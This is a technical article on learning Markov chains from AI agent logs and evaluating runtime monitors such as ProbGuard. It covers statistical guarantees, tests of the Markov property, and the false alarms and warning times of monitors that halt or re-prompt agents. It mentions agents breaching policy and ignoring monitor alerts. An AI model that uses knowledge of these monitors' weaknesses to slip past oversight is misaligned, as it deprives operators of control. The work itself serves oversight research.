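A result is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, with confidence 1 − δ, it lies within ε of the truth. For a single question, such as how likely a run is to breach the policy, Hoeffding's inequality says that

n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

runs are enough. An error of 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 185 runs, and an error of 0.02 takes 4,612. A chain fitted by plain counting gives the same answer as the raw rate, so the same number of runs is enough for the chain. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues rely on this for ProbGuard's driving application, where they calculate that an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 185 to 1,016 traces.

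An error of 0.1 is large for a rare failure. With that margin, the refund agent's breach risk could be anywhere from 1.5% to 21.5%. The guarantee also applies only to the risk from the start of a run, whereas ProbGuard needs the risk from the agent's current state. If only five of the 185 runs reached that state, the guarantee does not limit the error in the risk estimated from there.

Answering a single question may not require a model. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that direct sampling was significantly more accurate than model learning given the same amount of time. The learned models did well on systems with few states, such as random chains with eight, but could be far off on larger ones. In a leader-election protocol, the true chance of electing a leader within L rounds jumps as L increases, but the learned model smoothed out the jump. Their algorithms had to learn the states as well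 as the probabilities, so some of these errors may come from merging states incorrectly. A learned model can, however, answer questions nobody thought of when collecting the runs.

For household agents, ProbGuard aims at a stronger guarantee, which covers every question expressible in a logic called CTL. These include whether a run will ever reach any given set of states. Every state then needs enough visits:

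visits to s ≥ (1.1 κ)² × H.

Here H is a number of visits enough to estimate the transition probabilities out of s to within ε. It is at most ln(2/δ′)/(2ε²), where δ′ is δ divided by the number of states. The factor 1.1 allows for the bias that smoothing adds. The conditioning number κ measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities can grow in the answer.

For each target, let ℓ be the smallest number of steps within which a run has some chance of settling the outcome from every state where it is still open, and let q be the lowest probability, among those states, of settling it within ℓ steps. Then κ is the largest value of ℓ/q over all targets. In the refund chain, whether a breach occurs is still open in A and B. One step settles it with probability 0.2 from A and 1 from B, so κ = 1/0.2 = 5. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 split over two states, H is at most 219. The guarantee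 could therefore require 5.5² × 219, or about 6,600, visits to each of A and B, while the log has 250 and 150 respectively.

The conditioning number κ becomes very large when states mostly lead back to themselves. For example, a car might, in each tenth of a second, stop safely with probability 0.00001, break a traffic law with probability 0.00001 and otherwise drive on. Half of all runs then end in a violation. If the violation probability estimated from the log is 0.00002 instead, the model predicts violations in two thirds of runs. An error of one in 100,000 changes the result by 17 percentage points because the car passes through that state tens of thousands of times. For this chain, κ is 1/0.00002 = 50,000.

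In ProbGuard's driving chains, states led back to themselves with probabilities above 99.9%, transitions between states had probabilities below 0.00001, and κ was between 10 million and 100 million. With these values, the formula requires more than 10¹⁵ visits to each state, which at ten steps a second is over three million years of driving. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore used plain counts for driving and settled for the single-question guarantee. With plain counts, the estimated probability of any unseen transition is again zero.

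Some of this data requirement is unavoidable. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, proved that the amount of data needed to learn a chain from one long sequence of states necessarily depends on how often the chain visits its rarest state and on its spectral gap. The spectral gap measures how quickly the influence of the starting state fades, which happens very slowly in a chain that stays in the same state 99.9% of the time.

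Household tasks move forward from step to step, and their κ ranged from 1 to 481. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the stronger guarantee would take between 530 and about 100,000 traces. They used 30 per scenario in both domains. With 30 runs, the Hoeffding error on a single proportion is 25 percentage points, and a failure that never occurred in those runs could still occur in nearly 10% of all runs. They chose a small number to test whether the monitor gives useful warnings with little data, not to certify the model. That is a reasonable aim, since a monitor mainly has to rank dangerous states above safe ones. But 30 runs are too few to make a figure such as 0.86 from one of these chains accurate to two decimal places.

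For H, ProbGuard uses the Chen bound, which requires fewer visits when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Meggendorfer and colleagues say it is unclear how this bound follows from the earlier literature and whether it is correct.

A more common mistake is to keep collecting data and checking the interval until it is narrow enough, which Kueffner and colleagues compare to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". A 95% interval is valid for a number of runs fixed in advance. If the decision to stop depends on the data, collection can stop when the interval happens to be wrong. Kueffner and colleagues found this error in most of the published methods for MDPs that they reviewed. An operator would make the same error by refitting the refund chain every night and declaring success once the upper limit drops below 5%.

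One remedy is to divide δ among the checks. Kueffner and colleagues prefer confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with 95% confidence. The operator can then check as often as they like and stop at any time. Their tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best, but it must be given the possible transitions and be able to choose actions while sampling.

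All these bounds assume that the chosen states are Markov. If the log grew to 50,000 unchecked refunds with the same mix of order sizes, the interval around the pooled breach rate of 0.40 would shrink to less than half a percentage point on either side, but that rate would still be wrong for both small orders (0.325) and large ones (0.70). The Markov property therefore has to be tested before any claim about accuracy, except for claims about the overall breach rate from plain counting, which doesn't rely on that assumption.

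### Worst-case answers from interval MDPs

We can put the intervals into the model instead of computing one answer and attaching an interval afterwards. In an interval MDP, each transition has a range of possible probabilities. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) learn such models from counts in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. They compute a robust policy, the policy with the best result under the least favourable probabilities that the ranges allow. The calculation resembles the one for an ordinary MDP, but each step also searches the ranges for the worst set of probabilities that adds up to 1. Interval MDPs are a type of uncertain or robust MDP, a wider class in which the possible probabilities can form sets of other shapes.

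If the harness makes the refund agent always check first, only the interval for a breach from B affects the risk. With the Clopper–Pearson interval, the worst-case risk is 5.7%, compared with 2% in the ordinary MDP. A shop that tolerates 5% could not approve the change on this evidence. If it planned for 250 checked refunds and found five breaches, the upper limit would be 4.6% and it could approve the change. An agent that never checks has a worst-case risk of 55%, compared with 40% in the ordinary MDP.

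Worst-case answers can be too pessimistic when several probabilities are uncertain. If every transition in the refund chain has its own 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, the present agent's breach risk ranges from about 6% to 20%, whereas the bootstrap gave 7% to 16%. The first range is wider because each end assumes that all the estimation errors push the risk in the same direction. It still does not have 95% confidence, because that level applies to each interval separately. The intervals would have to be wider for all of them to hold at once with 95% confidence.

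Suilen and colleagues assume that the model-builder knows which transitions are possible, and they keep the lower end of every interval above zero so that none of these transitions drops out of the model. A payment time-out in B would get an interval from just above 0 to 2.4%, so the model-builder would not have to choose between 0 and 1/153 as its probability.

They also offer narrower intervals that start from a prior guess. The guess has a strength n, meaning that it counts for as much as n observations. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) gives the update after k occurrences in N visits:

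new lower end = (n × old lower end + k)/(n + N),

with the same formula for the upper end. Suppose that the shop expects a breach risk between 1% and 10% after a check and gives this guess a strength of 50. Three breaches in 150 visits change the interval to 1.75% to 4%. This would satisfy the shop's 5% limit, but only because of the guess. With a strength of 0, both ends would equal k/N and the interval would disappear. These intervals can widen again when new data contradict the guess, which is useful if a tool's behaviour changes, but they do not guarantee that the true probability lies inside them.

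## Testing whether the model matches the agent

A fitted chain can give a wrong forecast because of estimation error or misspecification. Estimation error occurs when the log has too few runs, so the estimated probabilities differ from the real ones by chance. If the states are wrong, the model is misspecified, and no set of probabilities on those states can describe the agent. Confidence intervals cover only estimation error, and so does the guarantee that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give for ProbGuard, because both assume that the states are Markov.

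A log that mixes easy and hard tasks shows why the difference matters. Suppose that an agent has a "retry" state and that 200 runs enter it. In 100 of them the task is easy, and the agent leaves the state with probability 0.5 at each step. In the other 100 the task is hard, and the probability is 0.1. An easy run spends 2 steps in the state on average and a hard run spends 10, so the log contains about 1,200 visits and 200 exits. Plain counting gives a probability of leaving of 200/1,200 = 1/6. The chain then predicts that (5/6)²⁰ = 2.6% of runs will still be stuck after 20 steps, but the true share is

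(0.5²⁰ + 0.9²⁰)/2 = 6.1%.

With 200 runs, estimation error could put the forecast anywhere between about 1.4% and 4.8%. With 20,000 runs, the range shrinks to between 2.5% and 2.8%. The extra runs remove nearly all the estimation error, but the forecast is still less than half the true value.

### The simulation lemma

A forecast many steps ahead combines many one-step probabilities, so their errors can accumulate. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much. It measures the error in a single step by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose that after every possible history the model's next-state probabilities are within ε of the agent's. Then, for any event that T steps are enough to settle,

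|Pr(event in the model) − Pr(event for the agent)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε.

The reason is that we can run the model and the agent side by side from the same state and pair their random choices so that they make the same move with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. They then follow the same path for all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. The event can turn out differently only if their paths differ, so its probability can differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 18.2 percentage points for 20 steps. Errors in a running total, such as the expected number of time-outs, can grow faster, up to T(T + 1)ε/2.

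The lemma's condition is demanding because it must hold after every possible history. The average probability of leaving the retry state is 0.30 among runs that have just entered it, and falls towards 0.10 as the easy runs leave. The chain uses a constant 1/6, so it is off by up to 0.133, and the lemma's bound on the error over 20 steps is 94 percentage points. The actual error is 3.5 points, because the chain's runs leave too slowly at first and too quickly later, and these errors partly cancel.

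For the eventual outcome of a complete run, they cancel entirely. Write v(s) for the agent's expected number of visits to state s per run, and P̄(s, s′) for the share of those visits that lead to s′. The error in the failure risk at the start of a run is exactly

Σ v(s) [P̄(s, s′) − P(s, s′)] h(s′), summed over all s and s′,

where P and h are the model's transition probabilities and risks. Plain counting estimates P̄, so even with badly chosen states the only error left is estimation error. This explains why the refund chain reproduces the rate of 23 breaches in 200 runs whether or not state A merges different situations. It also shows the cost of an error in one transition. If the true time-out rate in state A were 0.25 instead of 0.20, with fewer runs moving on to B, the breach risk would rise by 1.33 × 0.05 × (0.115 − 0.02), or 0.6 percentage points.

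The cancellation fails when a forecast has a step limit or starts from the middle of a run. These are the forecasts an operator needs a model for, so they are the ones to test.

### Held-out cross-entropy

The quickest test is to set some runs aside, fit the chain to the rest and compute the held-out cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability the chain assigns to each step in the runs set aside. All the steps of a run should go on the same side of the split, and so should repeated runs of the same task. Otherwise the chain can score well by memorising tasks.

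No particular score counts as a pass, because even a perfect model cannot predict an agent's random choices. The score is useful when compared with the scores of predictors that use less or more of the history. Cho and colleagues found averages of 2.44 bits with no context, 0.93 with the last activity and 0.73 with a longer memory. These are equivalent to guessing among 5.4, 1.9 and 1.7 equally likely activities. The last activity supplies most of the useful information, but the next activity also depends somewhat on earlier history.

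The amount varies by agent. On ATBench, a safety benchmark, adding up to seven earlier activities lowers the score only from 1.24 to 1.16 bits. On SWE-agent's traces it lowers the score from 1.07 to 0.69. A small recurrent neural network that could look back 50 steps reached 0.51 on SWE-agent, which suggests that some of the dependence goes back further still. (Cho and colleagues used a different split for the neural network, so the comparison is rough.)

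Held-out cross-entropy also reveals when a model has too many states. RPNI's oversized automata averaged 3.40 bits, worse than a model that uses no context. The problem is milder on Mind2Web, a set of 500 web-browsing traces, where the estimated uncertainty about the next activity rises from 0.74 bits given the last activity to 0.79 bits given the last two. Extra context cannot increase the true uncertainty, so the rise must come from estimating too many probabilities from too few traces.

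Cross-entropy is a poor test of how well a model predicts rare failures, because it averages over all steps. Suppose a model estimates the refund agent's breach risk from state B as 0.2% when it is really 2%. This tenfold error adds only about 0.015 bits per step. Mixed tasks are also hard to detect from cross-entropy. In the retry state, a predictor that remembers whether the agent has only just arrived scores 0.634 bits per visit, against 0.650 for the pooled estimate. The gap is this small even though the pooled forecast for 20 steps is wrong by more than half.

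### Replay fitness

Replay fitness is the share of a trace's steps that an automaton can follow. It measures whether the model allows the agent's transitions, but not whether their probabilities are right. It works well for detecting a model built for the wrong agent or with the wrong labels. When Cho and colleagues replayed traces from one dataset through an automaton built from another, fitness fell from nearly 1.0 to between 0.00 and 0.51.

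A fitness near 1.0 is almost no help in predicting whether a run failed. Cho and colleagues measured how well fitness predicts failure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Fitness scored about 0.50, no better than guessing. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the automata built from successful runs and from failed runs had identical structures. The two groups used the same transitions, but at different frequencies.

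The same problem would arise with the refund agent. If it began to skip the policy check on half of its visits to A instead of a fifth, its breach risk would double, but every trace would still replay perfectly. Smoothing by adding one to every transition count makes fitness useless, because the chain then gives every sequence of known states a positive probability and fitness is always 1.0. Fitness therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how often the automaton rejects traces that it should reject. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the steps of real traces, their automata rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled traces.

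### First-order against second-order memory

The Markov property can be tested more directly by fitting a second chain whose transition probabilities depend on the last two states. This second-order chain always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well as the first-order chain, because it has more parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this with a penalty of 2 per parameter. Write ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the log-likelihoods of the first-order and second-order chains, and k₁ and k₂ for their numbers of parameters. The difference is

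ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

and a negative value favours the second-order chain.

In the refund log, the agent refunds at once on 40 of its 200 first visits to A and on 10 of its 50 later visits, which is 20% both times. Remembering a time-out therefore does not improve the fit for this choice, and the first-order chain has the lower AIC. If the agent had instead refunded at once on 30 of the first visits and 20 of the later ones, plain counting would give the same policy in A, because the totals are unchanged. But the log-likelihood would improve by 6.9 with one extra parameter, giving a ΔAIC of −11.8, and the first-order chain would be rejected. In the retry state, the agent leaves on 30% of first visits and 14% of later ones, which gives a ΔAIC of −25.1.

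To check the test, Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 logs from a second-order chain and fitted a first-order chain to each. AIC rejected the first-order chain for all 15 logs, with ΔAIC between −1,540 and −1,310, but a test based on how long runs took to succeed did not reject it for any. They also generated 30 logs of 300 traces from a first-order chain with five states, and both tests accepted the first-order chain for all 30. TraceToChain therefore accepts a chain only if it passes both tests.

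Real agents give less clear-cut results. Jia and Li (2025), in *AutoTool*, recorded 6,014 tool calls in 322 runs of an agent carrying out text-based science experiments. The uncertainty about the next tool was 3.50 bits with no context, 2.52 given the last tool and 1.93 given the last two. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) with the improvement that chance would produce, strongly favoured second-order memory (p < 0.001). But 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) was 5,437, less than AIC's penalty of 7,828 for the second-order chain's 3,914 extra parameters, so AIC would favour the first-order chain.

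The two results are compatible. The likelihood-ratio test gives evidence that the second-to-last tool matters, although the p-value is only approximate because there are fewer than two calls per extra parameter. AIC indicates that 6,014 calls are too few to estimate a complete table of that tool's effects. Jia and Li computed the 1.93 bits on the same calls they used to estimate the probabilities, so part of the drop from 2.52 is probably overfitting. A comparison on held-out calls would show how much.

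Conversations with language models show a similar pattern. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looks at whether a behaviour in earlier turns makes it more likely in the next one. It reports that the most recent turn has by far the largest effect, but that the two turns before it still have a noticeable one.

The model that AIC selects depends on the size of the log. With a small log, AIC tends to select the first-order chain by default, while with a very large one it can reject that chain because of a dependence on earlier steps that is too weak to matter. History that helps to predict the next step also may not help to predict failures. When Cho and colleagues added the second-to-last activity to the surprise scores they used for predicting failure, the average AUROC fell by 0.021.

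Comparing a first-order model with a second-order one can also miss longer memory. If the refund agent always writes a note before it pays, the last two tool names before the outcome are "note" and "refund" whether or not the agent has checked the policy. The second-order model then predicts a breach no better than the first-order one.

### Time to success

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Tran-Truong and Le use it to compare the number of steps that successful runs take in the log and in the fitted chain. If the gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the chain has the wrong distribution of steps for successful runs.

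The same test applies to time in the retry state. The largest gap comes after two steps, when the chain predicts that 69% of runs are still stuck and the true share is 53%. This gap of 0.16 is well above the 0.096 required to reject the chain at the 5% level with 200 runs, so the test detects the problem, but only through the error at the start. The gap after 20 steps, which matters most for runs that get stuck, is 0.035, and detecting a gap of that size by itself would take about 1,500 runs.

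TraceToChain's version of the KS test uses only successful runs, so it can miss an error in how often runs fail. It also misses any dependence between steps that leaves the timing unchanged, as it did with the 15 second-order logs. With only 15 logs, the test's true rejection rate could be as high as 18%, but even that would be too low for the KS test to be the only check.

Tran-Truong and Le's held-out test on seven simulated agents accounts for failures, because it measures the share of all runs that succeed within each number of steps. The largest error, 0.053, is about as small as the test could have shown, since with 200 test runs per agent, chance alone can move an observed success rate near 50% by 0.07 in either direction.

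However, the simulator was itself a Markov chain, so the result leaves open whether a chain describes real agents.

### Calibration of predicted risk

If a model is calibrated, about 10% of the situations to which it assigns a 10% risk end in failure. To test this, an operator computes the predicted risk at one point in each held-out run, groups the runs by that risk, and compares each group's average prediction with its failure rate. The operator uses only one point per run because all the steps in a run share the same outcome, so they are not independent evidence.

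The test result also depends on the point in the run at which the model is tested. At the start of the retry state, the pooled chain predicts that 16.2% of runs will still be stuck ten steps later. The true share is 17.5%, so the chain looks well calibrated. Among runs that have already been stuck for ten steps, it still predicts that 16.2% will be stuck after ten more, but the true share is 35%, because nearly all the remaining runs are hard ones. A model meant for live monitoring therefore needs testing in the middle of runs. It should also be tested within groups that its states don't distinguish, such as large orders.

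Checking calibration takes a lot of data when failures are rare. From state B, the refund chain predicts 3 breaches in 150 new runs. If the true risk had doubled to 4%, we would expect 6 breaches. An operator who raises an alarm at 7 or more would get a false alarm only about 3% of the time if the risk had not changed, but would notice the doubling about 40% of the time.

A calibrated model can also be useless for telling runs apart, for example if it gives every run the overall breach rate of 11.5%. AUROC has the opposite weakness, since it measures only how well the model ranks runs by risk, and multiplying every predicted risk by ten would not change it. Cho and colleagues built a version of ProbGuard that used activities as states, and its risk scores had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.72 on five datasets. The scores therefore ranked runs somewhat better than chance, but AUROC does not measure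 whether runs with a predicted risk of 30% failed 30% of the time.

### Do the tasks differ, or does the agent change?

Suppose that the tests have rejected the pooled retry state because the probability of leaving falls from 0.30 towards 0.10 the longer a run is stuck. The tasks may differ in difficulty, each with a constant probability of leaving, so that the runs still stuck after many retries are mostly on hard tasks. Or the tasks may all be alike and the agent may get worse with every retry, perhaps because error messages fill its prompt. With one run per task, the log would look the same in both cases. The difference matters when deciding whether to restart a stuck run, because a restart brings the probability back up to 0.30 if the agent gets worse with each retry, but leaves it at 0.10 if the task is hard.

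Running each task twice can show whether tasks differ in how likely the agent is to get unstuck or are all alike. If each task has its own constant probability of the agent getting unstuck at each step, two runs that are both stuck after five steps are equivalent to one run stuck after ten. The share of such pairs should therefore equal the share of single runs stuck after ten steps, which is 17.5%. If all the tasks are alike, the two runs are independent and the share should be 0.311² = 9.7%, where 31.1% is the share of single runs stuck after five steps. About a hundred pairs are enough to begin distinguishing the two cases.

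Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, applies the same reasoning to a dispute over data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR plots an agent's success rate against the time people need for each task, and the rate falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained this curve by a constant failure rate per minute of human working time, which gives each agent a half-life. In 2026 Ord concluded from later analyses that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the curve cannot establish this, because a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same shape.

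Zhao's estimates from repeated runs of the same tasks then favoured a rate that rises during a task, rather than one that falls, for the five frontier models in one release of METR's data. In the next release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also warns that the rate could appear to rise because human time is only a loose measure of some tasks' difficulty. Agent logs are better suited to this test because they record every step of each run, whereas METR's data contain each task at only one length.

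Tran-Truong and Le propose a simpler check that needs only outcomes. If every task has the same success rate R, two runs of a task both succeed with probability R². If the observed share of pairs in which both runs succeed is higher than R², this indicates that success rates differ across tasks, and the excess equals the variance of those rates. Both checks can mislead if runs launched together share a cache or a tool outage, because such runs agree for reasons unrelated to the task. Zhao therefore recommends pairing runs from different batches.

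### Repairing the states

If the log records the type of task, the simplest remedy is to fit a separate chain to each type. In the retry example, this gives the correct 6.1%, and each chain still has 100 exits from which to estimate its probability of leaving. Dhodapkar and Pishori fit separate chains in this way to four types of workplace task.

If nobody recorded the type, the model-builder can include the number of retries so far in the state. This gives the correct average forecast whether the tasks differ or the agent changes, but it needs more data. Only about 39 of the 200 runs reach a tenth visit to the retry state.

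A higher-order chain amounts to a counter that stops early. A second-order chain distinguishes the first visit from all later ones, and a third-order chain also distinguishes the second visit:

| Share of runs still stuck | After 2 steps | After 10 | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 53% | 17.5% | 6.1% | 0.74% |
| First-order chain | 69% | 16.2% | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| Second-order chain | 60% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 0.20% |
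| Third-order chain | 53% | 18.5% | 5.0% | 0.36% |

Each extra step of memory improves the long-range forecast only a little, because a short history cannot fully distinguish a hard task from an easy one. In a model with many states, each extra step can also multiply the number of probabilities to estimate.

A mixture model treats the type of task as hidden and estimates the types from the runs. According to *Statistical inference for a mixture of Markov jump processes* (2021), the first mixture of Markov chains was the mover–stayer model, which Blumen and colleagues used in 1955 to study how workers change jobs. It assumes that some people never leave their initial state, while the rest follow an ordinary Markov chain. An agent caught in a permanent loop would be a stayer. For the retry state, the two types would be easy runs, which leave with probability 0.5 at each step, and hard runs,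 which leave with probability 0.1. A run that has been stuck for five steps is 95% likely to be hard, so the forecast can change during the run even though the visible state stays the same.

The basic mover–stayer model fixes each individual's type at the start. *A mover-stayer model with time-dependent stayer fraction* (2025) describes this assumption as often unrealistic. For an agent, a hard task may become easy when a broken tool starts working again. A hidden Markov model allows such changes because its hidden state moves according to a Markov chain and affects what appears in the log at each step.

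In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) use a hidden Markov model for language models that answer a series of benchmark tasks in one session. The probability of success on each task depends on the kind of task and the session's hidden state. They choose the number of hidden states by the log-probability of outcomes not used for fitting, which is the negative of their cross-entropy. Their experiments on four datasets suggest that treating outcomes as independent can make reliability estimates overconfident.

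Hidden states have no predefined meaning, so a model-builder has to infer what each one represents from its estimated probabilities. The operator of a live agent never sees which hidden state the run is in, so the forecast has to average the risks over the possible states, weighting each by its probability given the log so far.

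## Predicting failures and flagging odd runs with the model

A chain that fails some of these tests can still be good enough for some tasks. Operators mostly want to know whether a live run is likely to fail, or whether it looks unlike the runs in the log. Researchers have tried learned models on both, and the results are weaker than the best published figures suggest.

### ProbGuard's threshold rule

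At each step, ProbGuard finds the probability that a run from the agent's current state s never reaches an unsafe state. If h(s) is the chance of ever reaching one, that probability is 1 − h(s), and ProbGuard intervenes when

1 − h(s) < θ.

The operator sets the threshold θ, and a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. The chain stays fixed during a run, so ProbGuard can compute the probabilities beforehand and look them up. For household agents, a lookup takes under 50 milliseconds with 32 states, while computing them during the run takes about 430 milliseconds.

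The intervention can be a halt, a call to a person or an alert in the agent's prompt. In the kitchen example from Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, the agent plans to leave while the stove is on, and its probability of staying safe is 0.86. Because this is below θ = 0.9, ProbGuard adds an alert to the prompt with the safety rule, the current state and the risky transition, though the agent can still ignore it.

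The refund agent shows a limit of this rule. Its probability of avoiding a breach is 0.885 in state A and 0.98 in state B. With θ = 0.9, ProbGuard would flag every run at its first step, and with θ = 0.85 it would flag none. No threshold separates the 23 breaches from the 177 correct refunds, because every run starts in A, and the probability for A is an average over everything the agent might do there.

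An MDP does better if the harness shows each tool call to the monitor before executing it. In state A, an immediate refund has a 40% risk of a breach, and a policy check has a risk of 0.25 × 0.115 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 4.4%. A monitor that blocked every call with a risk above 10% would have stopped all 50 immediate refunds, which include 20 of the 23 breaches but also 30 of the 177 correct refunds (17%).

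### Warning times in driving

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. They used a simulator and seven scenarios that lead to a collision or a broken traffic law, and fitted each chain with only 30 traces per scenario. They measured the warning time from the first alarm to the violation and counted false alarms on safe drives from six scenarios.

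| Scenario | Warning at θ = 0.3 | At θ = 0.5 | At θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Red light (first) | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Red light (second) | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Red light (third) | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| Collision (first) | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Collision (second) | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
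| Safe drives flagged | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from the setting that flagged every safe drive. An alarm that sounds on every drive can give long warnings without predicting anything, so this figure is not evidence that the alarm can predict failures.

ProbGuard is best judged by the θ = 0.3 column. Four of the seven warnings there gave more than six seconds' notice, which is enough time to brake. The other three gave less than a second, and the shortest gave 0.01 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds ProbGuard takes to compute a risk while driving.

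The 0% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because Wang, Poskitt and colleagues do not give the number of safe drives. If they ran one per scenario, or six in total, the result is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. With ten per scenario, the limit would be about 5%.

They also compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how far quantities such as speed and distance are from breaking a rule. REDriver's strictest setting gave more warning time than ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios, the same in two and less in two. They report no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so the comparison doesn't settle which is better.

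In one left-turn scenario, ProbGuard estimated a slow-moving car's collision risk at 47% with no priority vehicle ahead and 57% with one. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call these estimates well calibrated but don't compare them with how often the car crashed.

### Halting or re-prompting a household agent

The second test did involve a language model. A ReAct agent, which alternates written reasoning with actions, carried out tasks in a simulated home using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well behind the frontier. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and 59.38% completed the task. These figures add up to 100%, so it seems that every run ended in one way or the other. That makes it possible to work out roughly what share of each kind the monitor stopped:

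| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe runs avoided | Completions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

The strictest halting setting cut unsafe runs from 40.63% to 2.60%, but mostly by stopping nearly all runs, so that only 13% either completed the task or became unsafe. Halting the same share of runs at random would have left 5.3% unsafe and 7.7% completed. ProbGuard did better, so the chain carries some information about risk, though not much. If we treat the four halting settings as points on one curve, the AUROC is about 0.63.

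Re-prompting the agent gives a much better trade-off than halting it. Re-prompting avoided 65% of the unsafe runs and lost 20% of the completions, while the halting setting with a similar loss avoided only 28% of the unsafe runs. A false alarm does less harm when the agent can reconsider and carry on. The benefit therefore depends on both the chain and how well the language model responds to an alert. The alert also changes the behaviour that the chain describes.

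### Failure prediction from completed runs

Cho and colleagues predict failure by a different route. They replay a run through their last-activity automaton and record, for each state, how often the run visited it, how long the messages were and how often errors occurred. They add five measures of surprise, such as the average over the run and the least likely transition. A classifier made of 200 small decision trees then learns from labelled runs which values go with failure. On held-out runs it scored as follows:

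| Dataset | Agent's work | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | Customer service | 0.941 |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 0.903 |
| ATBench | Tasks labelled safe or unsafe | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | Desktop use | 0.890 |
| τ²-bench airline | Customer service | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 0.799 |
| τ²-bench retail | Customer service | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | Desktop use | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | Coding (synthetic tasks) | 0.703 |

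These scores are good, but they did not come from a Markov chain alone. On SWE-agent, the surprise of a run's transitions scored 0.452, slightly worse than guessing. Failing coding agents tend to repeat the same loop of edits and tests, and each step of the loop is ordinary. Comparing a run's likelihood under a chain fitted to successful runs with its likelihood under one fitted to failed runs scored 0.626.

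The per-state features reached 0.813 in the same comparison. A classifier without the automaton, using only counts of activities and adjacent pairs and summaries such as run length, reached 0.793. The automaton therefore adds little on this dataset, and part of the gain comes from message lengths and error rates, which the simpler classifier did not use. On SWE-smith, transition surprise alone did as well as the per-state features (0.719 against 0.718).

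Completed runs can also contain the outcome being predicted. Cho and colleagues left out a mobile-phone dataset because its last activity is "complete" or "incomplete", which makes the AUROC 1.0. The problem is milder in SWE-agent, where the strongest sign of success is that the run ends by submitting its work. That information is not available to a live monitor until the run ends.

### Half-finished runs and early stopping

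To test prediction during a run, Cho and colleagues cut each run short and used a simpler classifier on the remaining part:

| Share of the run seen | SWE-agent | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.657 | 0.722 |
| 25% | 0.656 | 0.687 |
| 50% | 0.726 | 0.681 |
| 75% | 0.726 | 0.688 |
| 100% | 0.773 | 0.682 |

The paper reports that half a SWE-agent run gives 92% of the full AUROC (0.722 against 0.784 in cross-validation). This percentage makes half a run look better than it is, because guessing already scores 0.5. Half a run gives 78% of the full run's improvement over guessing. The halfway point is also unknown during live monitoring. Failing SWE-agent runs are 29 steps longer on average, so the length of the first half can itself hint at the outcome.

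They then simulated a monitor that would stop runs early, based on the number of different states visited and the cycle rate, which measures how much the agent returns to earlier states. On SWE-agent, it flagged a run 32% of the way through on average. Of the runs it flagged, 85.9% failed (precision), and it flagged 95.5% of all failed runs (recall). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.904.

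Flagging every run would have scored 0.914. SWE-agent failed on 84.3% of these tasks, so a monitor can reach high precision without distinguishing failed runs from successful ones. The published percentages imply that this monitor also flagged about 84% of the successful runs. Using it to stop runs early would have saved a lot of computing but thrown away most of the agent's useful work. Its flags were more informative on the airline tasks, where flagged runs failed 1.27 times as often as average. On the retail tasks, flagged runs failed slightly less often than average.

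At stricter settings, the monitor's flags do help distinguish failures from successes. Using the cycle rate alone with a threshold of 0.917, the monitor caught 38.9% of SWE-agent's failures while flagging roughly a tenth of its successes. At 0.957, it caught 11.3% of failures and flagged no successful runs. An operator could reasonably let a program restart flagged runs at that setting.

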